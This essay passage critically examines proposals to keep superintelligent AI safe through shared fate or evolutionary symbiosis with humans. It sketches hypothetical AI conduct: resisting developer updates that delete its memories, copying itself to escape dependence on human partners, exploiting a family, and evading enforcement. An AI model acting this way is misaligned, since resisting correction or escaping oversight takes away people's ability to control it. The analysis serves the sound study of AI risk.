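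The person is safer while holding something the AI lacks. If the shared tenth existed only in the person's memory, the person's death would reduce the total from 0.40 to 0.30. That would give the AI a reason to protect the person, but also a reason to interview them and store the answers. Once it had a complete record, the person could die without the AI losing any of its pattern.

Hendrycks encourages people to make such records because he hopes later generations will use them to restore the dead. He means the archives to be a safety net for living people, not a replacement for them. He also suggests an optional change to the formula that would give extra protection to anyone whose part of the pattern nobody could reconstruct in time. Better records would weaken that protection, and an AI that wanted someone's land could take it while keeping that person's record.

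An AI with these values would not want to delete its memories of a companion, for the same reason that Hinton's AI mother would keep her instincts. Developers might still delete those memories, and Hendrycks expects the AI to resist any update that does so. That resistance would help the companion, but it would also make the AI harder to correct if its attachment or anything else about it had gone wrong.

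*Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* rejects the idea that moral concern should vary with informational similarity. An AI could still follow a mistaken moral theory, but the studies Hendrycks cites do not show an AI giving up something valuable for a human companion.

### A partner that can leave

A shared fate restrains only an agent that cannot reproduce or persist alone. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) similarly describes a completed merger as an individual whose components can no longer reproduce independently. A superintelligence could probably reproduce and persist alone once machines could maintain its computers. In the example of the family's AI, one copy outside the family would make up for the lost child, and two would give the AI a net gain from exploiting the family. An AI could make millions of copies in the time it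 takes a child to grow up.

A superintelligence would notice that it was losing the ability to live alone, and could store a complete copy of itself somewhere safe. Mitochondria could do neither as they lost the genes they needed to live independently.

Selection on families would also be too slow. In the bacterial experiment, a generation of communities lasted 48 hours, so selection between wells could counter the faster growth of green cells within them. A human generation lasts 25 to 30 years, while major AI models appear months apart. A family's AI could go through dozens of versions before selection acted once on the pair. Rainey wrote in 2023 that such transitions were "imminently realizable". That may be true of a law about copying devices, but the evolved dependence he expects to follow would take many generations.

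People could try to bind AI to humans by forbidding any AI to run without a human partner and destroying those that did. This might work while people could enforce it. But enforcement, rather than a shared fate, would then restrain the AI, and a superintelligence that could evade enforcement would be free to leave the partnership.

### What people would give up

If humans and AI did become a single evolutionary individual, and neither could live or reproduce without the other, humanity's survival would be fairly secure, because the new individual would need people to reproduce. That would not make each person safe, just as a human body stays healthy partly by killing billions of its own cells every day.

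Rainey says that in every known transition, the parts have lost autonomy. In the complex cell, the partner that gave rise to the nucleus also took control of the one that became the mitochondria. He warns that whichever part is best placed to coordinate the whole may end up in charge, and that having made the AI would not protect people.

Hochberg is less troubled. The institute quotes him as saying that such a change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because past losses of autonomy led to more complex and stable forms of life. But the people who became parts of a larger whole might not be better off, since selection would favour whatever helped the whole reproduce, including making people content, obedient or easy to replace.

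Shi (2026) argues in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* that an evolutionary individual would need further organisation to become a single cognitive individual. Without it, the people inside such a unit could go on thinking and suffering as separate minds, and might still notice what they had lost, while the larger unit governed their work and their children.

According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025), Rainey and Hochberg want people to steer towards cooperation with AI while keeping human agency. Those aims conflict in the route Rainey thinks most promising, a law that makes every child inherit an AI, because it would take away parents' freedom to raise a child without one long before selection had changed anybody.
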